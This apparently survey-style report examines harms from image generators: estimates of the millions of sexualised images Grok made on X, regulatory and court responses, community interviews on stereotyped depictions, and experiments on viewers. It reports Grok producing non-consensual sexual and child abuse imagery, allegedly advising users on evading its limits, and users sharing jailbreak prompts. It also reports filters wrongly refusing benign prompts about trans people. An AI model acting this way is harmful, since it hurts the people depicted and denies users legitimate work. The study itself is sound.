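Grok published its images on X, so outsiders could collect them. Three groups did: Bouchaud (*Grok Unleashed*, 2026), the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), and The New York Times (2026).

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, collected without selecting for content | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
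| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days |

The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample. Grok had made about 4.6 million images in the period, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, so the estimate for the whole is

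12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a random sample this large, chance could shift the result by only about 30,000 images in either direction. The estimate for children, about 23,000, is less precise because it is scaled up from 101 images. Chance alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000. Both ranges assume that every image was classified correctly. The CCDH used AI to help classify the images, and it is hard for software or people to judge whether a figure looks 17 or 19.

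The New York Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify the sexual ones, and its journalists then checked a selection by hand. Its figure of 1.8 million is larger than the number of images it examined, so it must also be an extrapolation. The CCDH estimated that there were almost two million sexualised images of women over 11 days, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The two results are close, so neither is likely to be wildly wrong.

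Bouchaud's category of "minimal attire" differs slightly from sexualised imagery. It includes innocent beach photographs and can miss sexualised images that show little skin. About 2% of his images showed somebody whom Google's Gemini model judged to be 18 or younger, but these images may not all have been sexual. His figure is therefore compatible with the CCDH's 0.5% for sexualised images of children.

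None of the estimates gives the number of victims. AFP pointed out that the CCDH did not report how many of the images lacked the consent of the person shown. Some pictures may have shown invented people, and some users may have edited photographs of themselves. One person can also appear in many images. A girl who has joined a class action alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at the age of 11, according to SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026). Virginia and Oregon speak of millions of victims, but the image counts are not enough to confirm or refute that.

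### What X changed, and what remained possible

X first restricted some of the image features to paying users on 9 January. In the two days before, Musk had published or reshared at least 30 posts celebrating Grok's users and features, according to Indicator. A paywall reduces the number of people who can request an image and gives the company their payment details, but it does not make Grok refuse any requests. Virginia argues that it "simply made that generation profitable".

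On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also promised to block images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever such images were illegal. On the same day, Musk wrote that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones. To apply that rule, the system has to distinguish real people from imaginary ones.

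In a second sample, which AI Forensics took on 13 and 14 January, the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen from 53% to below 10%, which suggests that X's measures had some effect. The sample covers the day of the announcement and the day before, so the paywall or a less publicised change probably accounts for part of the fall. Users may also have asked for fewer such images once governments and the press were paying attention.

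People could still make far more explicit images on Grok's website and in its separate app than on X. The company had evidently not removed the ability to make sexual images, but had restricted it more on X. This large gap is the best evidence that the harm entered at the integration stage, although the website and X may have run different versions of Grok and attracted different users.

The restrictions on X were also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when the user said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, five months after the announcement, journalists found that the company was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*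 (2026). In November, Virginia and Oregon alleged that Grok could still make such images and advised users on how to get round its limits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

X blamed its users. In a statement on 23 November, its safety team wrote that people had deliberately got around the safeguards, and that the company had since strengthened them and was working with the police. In July, xAI had sued a man who, it alleged, used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). Users are responsible for what they ask for, and some did trade "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to get around a model's restrictions. But in late December and early January, a photograph and a few plain words were often enough to produce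 sexualised images.

Training data's role in these incidents is unclear. In a proposed class action in California, a plaintiff alleges that xAI trained Grok on the abusive images it had generated, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court has ruled on this. Cleaner data might not have prevented the abuse images, since a model may combine subjects it learned separately. It would also have done little to prevent the bikini images, because removing swimwear from a dataset would remove most pictures of beaches and swimming pools.

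### Regulators and courts

Indonesia and Malaysia announced temporary bans on Grok in January 2026. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content and review how Grok works, and that French officials widened an existing investigation of X to include deepfakes. These governments acted within weeks, but the formal investigations in Britain and the European Union were still open in late 2026.

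Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has been investigating since 12 January whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act, which include protecting users from intimate images shared without consent and from CSAM. On 3 February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, and later that month it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok from their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The Act does not cover how the standalone Grok service generates images, so Ofcom cannot investigate that service for illegal ones, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. AI Forensics found the most explicit pictures on that service.

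On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X. X had corrected this problem, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law. If it decides that X did, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

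The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also undecided on 3 December. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether adding rules is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The ban does have the advantage of addressing the tool itself, whereas a regulator that relies on a law about social networks first has to establish that the tool is part of one.

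In the United States, most of the action is in the courts. These were the main cases and their status in late 2026:

| Who brought the case | Main allegation or aim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Women shown in sexual deepfakes (proposed class action) | xAI failed to build in safeguards | In September, a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| City of Baltimore | Breach of the city's consumer protection law | Filed in March |
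| xAI, against Minnesota | To block a state ban on nudification tools | xAI failed to block the law in September |
| Virginia and Oregon, separately | X and xAI misled consumers about their safeguards | Filed on 23 November, unresolved |

A court refused to pause the class action against xAI, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but that decision does not settle who was responsible. Minnesota's ban on nudify apps has been in force since 1 August and allows fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). California's attorney general has been investigating xAI since January.

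Virginia and Oregon rely on consumer protection laws, so their cases depend partly on what the companies promised. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue on that ground. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. If a court accepts this, a company could be liable for a decision made at the integration stage even if its public statements were accurate.

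### How failures come to light

A case report can establish that a failure happened, and sometimes why, but it rarely gives a rate. The Grok estimates are an exception because the images were public and somebody could count all of them. Nobody outside the companies can randomly sample the pictures people make privately in ChatGPT, in Copilot Designer or on Grok's own website, so the best-measured incident may not be the largest. The 65% figure for Grok also covers a short period when many people came to it for this purpose, so it cannot be applied to other products or even to Grok in other months.

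Companies write most of the explanations of these incidents and have an interest in which ones people accept. Google described a well-meant correction that went too far, while X described users who broke its rules. Both accounts may be partly or entirely true, but an outsider would need the companies' prompt logs and test results to check them.

Other sources can look more independent than they are. The complaints by Virginia and Oregon draw heavily on investigative journalism and the CCDH's count, so the same figure in a newspaper and a lawsuit is not two pieces of evidence. Figures also change as people repeat them. The Record reported the CCDH's 11-day period as eight days, and Vergnolle reported its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children as "at least" 23,000 images of CSAM. Not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of CSAM, and the true number could be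 lower than an estimate from a sample.

Incidents that attract no press mostly go unrecorded. Gemini's images of Vikings were easy to understand from a single screenshot, and they suited an existing political argument. Jones complained inside Microsoft for about three months before his story became widely known. Only a research benchmark revealed how often Nano Banana 2 returned no image for neutral prompts. Quality-of-service harms are especially easy to miss because each user sees only their own failed request and may try again.

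Compulsory reporting could fill some of these gaps if companies report on the right products. Under the Digital Services Act, X must assess the risks of its service every year. It has published three reports on these risks, and none mentions Grok. In one, X rated the spread of CSAM on its service a "low risk item".

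## Interviews and workshops with people depicted and people who use the tools

People rarely report pictures with undramatic faults, so researchers have to ask about them. Asking also uncovers faults that software has no label for. A classifier can count the women in a set of images, but it probably takes somebody from Bangladesh to notice that their saris are in an Indian style.

### Three complaints from South Asia

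For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) recruited 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. About half were academics, and the rest worked in museums and the arts or knew the culture from living in it. Each person joined two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. After the first, they suggested prompts, which the researchers developed into a set of 120 and ran through two of four image generators. In the second, each participant judged the images from four or five prompts.

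Participants complained that the models did not recognise important parts of their cultures. One prompt was "Heer Ranjha", the names of two lovers in a famous story from rural Punjab. The pictures left out Heer, the woman. Ranjha comes from a farming family, but one Pakistani participant compared the man in the pictures to a stereotypical north Indian monarch. The models could imitate Monet and Picasso, but not well-known painters from any of the three countries.

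Participants also found that the models defaulted to dominant cultures. The prompt "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches. For South Asia, the models defaulted to India, so a prompt for Bangladesh's Language Day, which honours the Bengali language, produced images with Hindi text. For India, they defaulted to the culture of upper-caste people in the north.

A third complaint was that the images repeated outsiders' clichés. A Pakistani participant had hoped the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" would show the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but it produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws.

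Most automated audits would miss all this. Software that sorts faces into four or seven ethnic categories can't tell a Bangladeshi family from an Indian one. A check of whether images match their prompt would probably have passed those for "A Dalit family celebrating Diwali in their house" (Dalits are at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy). A Dalit academic saw that the images showed an upper-caste celebration, without the features of a Dalit one.

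Qadri and colleagues did not vary the wording of prompts systematically, so they cannot say which words, or which part of a model, led to these results. They also required participants to speak English, and they suspect that their group was mostly urban and upper-class. Such participants may be quicker than others to object to images of dusty streets, though one Indian participant objected on behalf of villagers, saying that the models made Indigenous communities look dirty when their homes are clean even where people are poor.

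### Looking for oneself among 50 pictures

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) combined interviews with a larger exercise. They showed 133 crowdworkers 50 images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated from the prompt "a front-facing photo of a person". Each worker picked 20 and arranged them from most to least like what they had expected. The researchers also calculated how closely each image resembled the other 49.

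Of the five most typical images, four appeared in 31 to 39 of the 133 arrangements, while the average image appeared in 53 (133 × 20 / 50). The image that people most often placed near the top was only the 40th most typical. The exercise shows that the model's most typical person was not the one most people had in mind. It can't establish Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that users were generally dissatisfied, because everyone had to fill the bottom places, even someone who liked all 50 pictures.

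The 14 interviews are better evidence of dissatisfaction. Most of the interviewees looked at pictures of people of their own nationality and gender. For "woman from Venezuela", 8 of the 50 images were black squares, which appear when Stable Diffusion's safety filter hides a picture as unsuitable. Some of the women in the other images were naked. The Venezuelan interviewee was too angry to talk for the first few minutes of the task. She and two other women were angry to learn what the squares meant, although an audit might count the eight squares as successes for the filter.

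A Bangladeshi woman from an Indigenous community was disappointed to find nobody who looked like her in 50 pictures, but this does not prove that the model underrepresents her community. If a group makes up 1% of a population and the model shows its members in 1% of pictures, a set of 50 will include none of them about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). An Indian man from a city thought it made sense for the model to show mostly rural people, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had still expected one or two pictures of people like him.

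Interviews can also suggest what to measure. An Egyptian woman complained that the model seemed stuck in the age of the pharaohs. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) later used automated comparisons to look for such clichés in many images. It found Egyptians wearing the nemes, a pharaoh's striped headcloth, while cooking or sitting on an aeroplane. People from Papua New Guinea appeared shirtless, with face paint and feathered headgear, whatever they were doing. The comparisons can show that pictures of different activities look alike, but a person still has to recognise that the clothing is unrealistic.

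### Disabled people and their equipment

In eight focus groups reported in *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024), 25 disabled people found that text-to-image models repeatedly reduced each disability to an archetype. *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they identified 17 stereotypes across the sessions, including unhappy people in wheelchairs, superheroes, scenes that looked like horror films, and badly drawn equipment. Some stereotypes, such as the overuse of wheelchairs, are visible only across a set of pictures. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) recounts that disabled people have also objected that the equipment can be more prominent than the person using it.

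The complaints persist with newer models. For *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked for three months with a Kenyan organisation for people with impaired vision and two organisations for people with dwarfism, one in Kenya and one in the United States. Each organisation collected photographs that it thought represented its members well. A language model turned some of these into prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, Google's Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated about 300 images per organisation. The researchers removed the clearly offensive ones, and a representative of each organisation rated the rest from 1 to 5.

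The representatives used the whole rating scale. They liked some pictures very much, usually because the people looked natural and respected. They rated others lower because the disability was missing or shown incorrectly. In a few pictures, a person with dwarfism was of average height or looked like a child.

One picture showed a woman of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan representative approved of the blackboard but thought the woman looked like a child in uniform and could easily fall off the stool. The stools her community uses fold up and have a second step. A program that checks whether the image contains a stool would have passed it. Thieme and colleagues also cite evidence that common automatic scores can penalise accurate pictures of disabled people's equipment and reward wrong ones, such as a Braille display drawn as a sheet of paper.

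These ratings can't be generalised to how the models depict disabled people overall. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, chose these two disabilities partly because an internal review had found especially many faults in how the models depicted them. This choice makes the models look worse than they are overall, but removing the offensive pictures has the opposite effect. Each set of ratings also came from one person, although all three raters had consulted other members about what good pictures should show.

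In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) asked 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs to write and edit their own prompts. They found that rewording the prompts mostly failed to produce better pictures. This is a quality-of-service harm as well as a representational one, because these users do extra work and often still don't get a usable image.

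### When users want the stereotype

People who ask for pictures of a group often do not belong to it. Mack and colleagues asked 103 Americans, about a third of them disabled, to imagine that they needed pictures for a presentation about people with disabilities. They rated how likely they would be to use pictures from DALL·E 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Pictures with a stereotype averaged 4.1, and pictures without one averaged 4.8.

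Some participants then read a one-page explanation of the stereotypes, and their ratings of the stereotyped pictures fell by about 0.6 points. Feedback from an AI model on each picture had no detectable effect. Two disabled participants who had given 7 to a picture of a blind person in a blindfold changed their ratings to 1. A third disabled participant still gave 5 to a picture of a woman with epilepsy after noting that it suggested a life defined by suffering.

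Many participants wanted the person in the image to "look" disabled, and some would accept a stereotype to achieve this. This is understandable, because an ordinary portrait doesn't show that someone has epilepsy or post-traumatic stress disorder. If a developer removed every visual cliché, users might therefore complain that the pictures no longer showed what they had asked for. In a follow-up with ten people, some participants who wanted to avoid a stereotype had trouble writing a prompt that removed it.

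### Trans and non-binary people

In *Stereotypes and Smut*, Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) first had six people label 984 images from DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. About 12% of the images from prompts with "trans" or "transgender" contained nudity or implied nudity, a significantly higher share than for prompts that just used "man", "woman" or "person".

DALL·E 2's safeguards created a different problem by refusing some requests for a smiling transgender person stroking a dog on a couch while accepting the same request for a man or a woman. The researchers suspect that the combination of "stroking" and "transgender" triggered the filter. Some prompts with "cisgender", which describes people who are not trans, also failed, so the filter may have reacted more to the words than to the people they describe.

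Ungless and colleagues then surveyed 35 people who were not cisgender and interviewed four of them. They asked about seven ways a model could handle words such as "transgender". Most respondents disliked the quick fixes. If the model ignored the word, trans people would disappear from the pictures. The interviewees feared that a warning about offensive content would make the community itself seem offensive, although some survey respondents found a warning fairly acceptable.

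One non-binary person interviewed by Ghosh and colleagues called the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures of non-binary people "women-lite", a complaint that an audit with only two gender labels could not have recorded. The researchers checked this by comparing the images with those for "woman" and "man". The similarity scores were between 0.64 and 0.78 for women and between 0.38 and 0.46 for men, which supports the complaint.

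The models in both studies date from 2022, so the complaints don't establish how the products of late 2026 depict trans and non-binary people. The studies are better evidence for the value of asking the people depicted than for criticisms of any current model.

### Artists as users and as sources

Many artists use text-to-image tools and also made pictures that developers trained these tools on. Fifteen artists from ten countries, all of whom already worked with text-to-image models, discussed both roles in a series of online workshops around the end of 2022.

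These artists thought safeguards could be harmful. They valued the models' glitches and strange results, and worried that developers would remove them. Some also wanted to generate stereotyped or offensive images to criticise the society that produced them. A British artist wanted to be able to switch off every restriction, while a French one wanted finer control but was happy to keep some limits, such as those on pornography. Tests of wrongly blocked prompts count only requests that the researchers consider harmless, so they leave out some that artists would also consider wrongly blocked.

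The artists did not want such pictures to circulate everywhere. They argued that an image that exposes a prejudice when shown in a gallery can spread it when used in an advertisement. Neither a classifier nor a dataset audit can determine whether such an image is harmful, because the picture is the same in both places.

The artists, whose work could end up in training data, wanted a meaningful right to consent. One feared that imitation would dilute an artist's style and damage their reputation, since viewers can't reliably tell who made a picture. The same participant said that someone had further trained a model on photographs of a fellow artist, which then produced realistic pictures of him doing things he had never done. The fellow artist objected to having no control over these pictures. Another participant, from Kenya, had looked through LAION-5B and found mislabelled pictures of Maasai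 people.

The artists expected both losses and gains in income. A Polish filmmaker thought that crew members in less prominent jobs could lose work. A self-taught artist from Zimbabwe hoped that the tools would open creative industries to people in places with few art schools. These were predictions, and measuring the effect would require records of commissions and pay from before and after the tools arrived. The group probably viewed the tools more favourably than artists in general do, because the organisers recruited only people who used the models, through Google's arts institute and the participants' own contacts. This excluded, for example, any illustrator who had lost clients to a generator and refused to use one.

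### What small groups can find

A small group is good at discovering common complaints. If a tenth of a community would object to something, a random sample of 25 people will include at least one of them 93% of the time:

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93

A sample of 25 people has a 22% chance of including someone who would make a complaint that only one person in a hundred would make. It also gives only a rough estimate of how common a complaint is. If 5 of the 25 object, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%.

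Even these ranges assume random selection, but researchers chose most of these participants for their knowledge or connections. What participants notice depends on who they are. In the focus groups on South Asia, only Dalit participants described the clichés about Dalits in depth, and Pakistanis and Bangladeshis objected to the Indian default more strongly than Indians did. Ungless and colleagues surveyed 35 people, of whom 30 were white and 34 lived in North America, Europe or Australia. None of their four interviewees was a trans woman, so the interviews could have missed serious complaints from trans women.

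How much the number of participants matters depends on the claim. One person who can read Bengali is enough to establish that a sign is in the wrong script. The number matters more when the question is whether a picture of a village demeans the people who live there, because members of a community may judge that differently.

At a workshop in Kenya with 16 people with impaired vision, all from Nairobi, some feared that rural pictures would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised that leaving out the countryside would exclude people who lived there. The organisation's representative decided to visit rural members to consult them. He unexpectedly met many blind and partially sighted farmers, and he added farming to the collection. If the researchers had stopped after the workshop, they might have reported that the community disliked rural pictures.

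A representative of the American organisation made a similar point about unpleasant realities. People with dwarfism often have to put up with strangers staring at them. She was open to images of a world without this, but said she would also feel validated if some pictures still showed it. Developers would therefore not meet her request by removing every negative scene.

### More pictures or fewer

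Many participants wanted developers to train models on better pictures of their communities. Of the seven proposals in the survey by Ungless and colleagues, adding training images was by far the most popular, and it was the only one that would have trained the model to depict non-cisgender people better. Four of the others would have made the model ignore words about gender, one would have added a warning, and one would have changed nothing.

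Even so, some respondents feared that a labelled collection of images of trans people could be used to train software to pick out trans people in photographs. Ungless and colleagues therefore released their own generated images only on request.

Participants in the South Asian focus groups disagreed as well. Some hoped that image models could bring neglected folk art to a wider public. One Indian participant expected the opposite for kalamkari, a traditional way of decorating cloth, arguing that the easier a traditional design is to mass-produce, the easier it is to push aside the people who practise the craft. A Pakistani participant doubted that fair representation was possible at all, because so much existing material comes from elsewhere, and wondered whether it would be better to opt out. More accurate training data would resolve the complaint about Heer Ranjha but worsen the problem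 with kalamkari.

Members of the disability organisations worried that people would use the images for bullying, or that their own faces would be recognisable in generated pictures. The organisations tried to take these fears into account when they collected pictures. In Kenya, members with impaired vision agreed to leave out photographs that showed strangers and to ask relatives for permission. The American organisation avoided the problem of children's consent by asking adults for pictures from their own childhoods. But each organisation had agreed to make its finished collection public, so its members have little practical control over who downloads it.

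The aim was to collect 400 photographs per organisation, far fewer than the billions of images in a web dataset. Thieme and colleagues therefore see such collections as a basis for evaluating models and adjusting existing ones. Using them only for evaluation would address part of the members' fear, because the generator would never be trained on their faces.

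## Experiments on people who see generated images

Most claims that skewed generators harm society assume that demeaning images change how viewers treat the people they demean. Interviews can't test this, because people can explain why a picture demeans them but not whether it changes how others treat them. Researchers instead show generated images to randomly chosen participants and then ask them to judge something else, such as a job applicant. These experiments concern the use stage, because they measure an image's effect on viewers regardless of which part of the system made it skewed.

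### Hiring after seeing generated faces

Alvero and colleagues, whose audit found that generators draw unusually attractive people, also tested whether seeing such faces affects how people judge real ones. They asked 570 US adults to assess applicants for a "Customer Success Associate" job. All participants first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each person was. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups.

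Each participant then rated 20 profiles. Eight showed an unedited photograph of a real person, a retouched version of the same photograph, or an AI-generated face, depending on the participant's group. The other twelve had photographs of real people and were identical for everyone. The written qualifications did not vary between groups, and no profile gave a name. Participants scored each candidate's hireability and trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and decided whether to advance the candidate to an interview.

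These are the results for the twelve identical candidates:

| Faces on the other eight profiles | Participants | Advanced to interview | Hireability | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 189 | 77.4% | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 191 | 78.2% | 5.26 | 5.23 |
| AI-generated faces | 190 | 72.5% | 5.07 | 5.00 |

On average, participants who had seen the generated faces advanced 8.7 of the twelve candidates, compared with 9.3 in the group with unedited photographs. The effect can also be expressed as an odds ratio:

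(72.5 / 27.5) / (77.4 / 22.6) ≈ 0.77

The odds of an interview were about 23% lower. Adjusted for how strict each participant was, hireability was 0.15 points lower and trustworthiness was 0.17 points lower. Retouched photographs had no detectable effect on any of the three measures.

Participants rated candidates whose profiles had generated faces slightly higher than those with unedited photographs, by 0.16 points for hireability and 0.13 for trustworthiness, and advanced both groups about as often. Applicants with generated portraits might therefore gain a small advantage over those with unedited photographs.

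Whether anyone would miss out on a job depends on how the employer chooses applicants. If a company always interviews its ten highest-rated applicants and the images lower every rating equally, the same ten people get interviews. The effect matters more if applicants need a minimum score, or if a recruiter sees generated faces before judging some applicants but not others.

### What the hiring result does not settle

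The experiment used generated faces that people had already rated as very attractive. These faces averaged 5.75 on a seven-point scale, while the unedited photographs averaged 2.99. In the audit, the highest-rated generator averaged 5.16, and Google's Nano Banana Pro averaged 3.47. If a company filled its website with typical pictures from Nano Banana Pro, recruiters would see much less attractive faces than the generated ones in the experiment.

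The comparison with retouched photographs does not establish whether attractiveness or something peculiar to generated images was the cause. The retouching smoothed and brightened the skin, which raised the score from an automated attractiveness program by only about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. The generated set also had a different ethnic mix. It included two Indian and two Brazilian faces, for example, while the photographs included two East Asian ones. A fourth group that saw photographs of real people, as attractive as the generated faces and matched for ethnicity, would have helped separate these explanations. If those photographs had the same effect, advertisements with fashion models would be as much of a concern as generated faces.

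Contrast is the obvious explanation for the lower ratings, since an ordinary face looks worse after a beautiful one. Alvero and colleagues looked for two patterns that contrast might produce: the largest drop for the candidate immediately after a generated face, and a continuing fall as participants saw more such faces. They found neither, but the experiment may have been too small to detect them.

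The statistical evidence is also modest. After correction for testing three outcomes, the p-values were 0.037 for both hireability and interviews and 0.011 for trustworthiness. The tests were one-sided, meaning they can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The researchers registered that choice in advance, so it is legitimate. But two-sided tests with the same correction would give about 0.074 for hireability and interviews and 0.021 for trustworthiness, so only trustworthiness would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The results held when the researchers excluded participants who gave the same rating throughout. The experiment covered one job and one session, so a replication with a different job and ordinary generated faces would be valuable.

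### Who looks like a financial manager

Generated images could also change which people viewers associate with a job. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this with Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six real people, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups (White, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task.

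The experiment had 100 participants, including a control group that saw abstract patterns called fractals in place of the managers. The share of choices that went to White men changed as follows:

| Images shown between the two tasks | Before | After | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 |
| Fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 |

The two changes differ by about 7 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 13 points. Glickman and Sharot found the effect again in a follow-up with a slightly different task. The pictures also moved people's choices further from the actual share of men in these jobs, at least in the United States, where it is 44.3%. Men of all three groups received 53.7% of the choices before people saw the pictures and 58.4% afterwards.

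The fractals are a weak control, however. Participants knew they were looking at AI pictures of financial managers and were then asked who looked like a financial manager, so some may have treated the pictures as a hint about the answer without changing their beliefs. A control group shown generated managers of mixed gender and ethnicity would have received the same kind of hint without the skew.

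AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, did compare skewed pictures with mixed ones. In four experiments, Americans looked at six generated faces, described each one, and then estimated a percentage:

| Question | Skewed set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| How many US chefs, dietitians or journalists are White? | All White | One face from each of six racial groups |
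| How many US accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors are men? | All men | Three men, three women |
| How many Middle Eastern men have beards? | All bearded | Varying facial hair |
| How many Middle Eastern women wear a head covering? | All covered | Half covered |

For each question, another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures. People who saw the mixed sets gave lower estimates than this group on all four questions. The skewed sets raised estimates on three questions but had no significant effect on the one about White people. AlDahoul and colleagues planned the experiments to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, so the experiments could easily have missed smaller ones.

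The paper describes lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but a lower estimate is not always more accurate. In the mixed set for the first question, one person in six was White. Anyone who took those six pictures as typical of American journalists would badly underestimate the share who are White. The experiment shows that six pictures can raise or lower an estimate, which is not the same as reducing prejudice. It also has the same weakness as the experiment on financial managers, because people answered just after seeing pictures that seemed relevant to the question.

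### A null result and a failed replication

*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this problem by using a less obvious measure, the implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words with two keys. Someone who associates brilliance with men will tend to be faster when "he" and "genius" share a key than when "she" and "genius" do. A score of 0 means no difference, and a positive score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

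The participants thought that they were evaluating a new image generator. They picked prompts from a list, saw four Stable Diffusion images for each, and counted how many looked like real photographs. The list had twelve occupations, such as physicist and nurse, and six neutral subjects, such as books. The first of three studies had 833 participants in five groups:

| Images for each occupation | Average test score |
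|---|---|
| None (neutral subjects only) | 0.20 |
| All four fit the gender stereotype | 0.18 |
| Three fit it, and the fourth was random | 0.15 |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 |
| All four contradicted the stereotype | 0.10 |

Stereotyped pictures did not increase the measured bias. When all four pictures were stereotyped, an increase of up to 0.16 standard deviations was within the margin of error, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible. Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already strong and that a few dozen more stereotyped pictures added little to it. None of the picture sets changed how strongly participants openly agreed that men are more brilliant than women.

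Pictures that contradicted the stereotype did not reliably reduce bias compared with neutral pictures. Bias was 0.29 standard deviations lower in the first study, 0.13 lower in the second (not statistically significant) and 0.08 higher in the third. Weighted by the number of participants, the average reduction was about 0.11, with a margin of error from roughly −0.01 to 0.23. In the second study, people who saw these pictures did show significantly less bias than people who saw no pictures, but only just (p = 0.049).

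Sim and colleagues note that the third study took place shortly after the 2025 US presidential inauguration, when news about diversity policies may have tired people. They did not test this explanation, and chance is a simpler one.

Research on ordinary online images has found clearer effects. Sim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Douglas Guilbeault and others, in which people who saw stereotyped Google images of occupations showed more gender bias on both explicit and implicit measures. Generated images could plausibly do the same, but this study isn't evidence that they do. Because the studies used different images and tasks, comparing them can't show whether a generated picture is more or less persuasive than a photograph.

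### Which pictures people choose

People who view generated images are often also the users who choose which ones others see. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. People were more likely to pick a stereotyped image when the generator offered more of them, though their prior biases also mattered. Warning people about stereotypes led them to avoid the ones they considered harmful but not those they considered harmless. A user making a careers leaflet who sees no harm in showing the pilot as a man will therefore probably still choose that image after a warning.

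Few people say that they want a generator to exaggerate. In the third study by Sim and colleagues, participants chose how a generator should depict women and men at work:

| Preferred policy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Match the real workforce | 44.0% |
| Show equal numbers | 32.4% |
| It doesn't matter | 18.3% |
| Contradict the stereotype | 4.0% |
| Exaggerate the real differences | 1.3% |

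Support was divided between the two leading options, equal numbers and matching the real workforce, so neither would satisfy most users as the default. Women's preferences also depended on which pictures they had seen. Those who had seen only neutral pictures mostly chose the real workforce, while those who had seen balanced or counter-stereotypical pictures mostly chose equal numbers. Men's preferences did not change detectably.

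### Body image

Generated images of people can also affect how viewers see themselves. Mental health experts cited in Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026) say that AI-generated influencers are adding to a renewed fashion for extreme thinness on social media. Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026), in *How AI’s distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, examined generated pictures of athletes and found exaggerated, probably unattainable bodies. They did not study viewers, so their findings do not show that such pictures contribute to body dysmorphia.

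*Filtering Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which 296 women who regularly used social media rated ten AI-generated Instagram pictures of female influencers. Their body satisfaction fell on both measures used. But every participant saw generated pictures, so the experiment cannot show that photographs of real influencers would have done less damage. Some of the fall may also have come from filling in a questionnaire about their own bodies, rating ten other women and then filling it in again. A group that rated pictures of landscapes would have shown how much of the fall came from this procedure.

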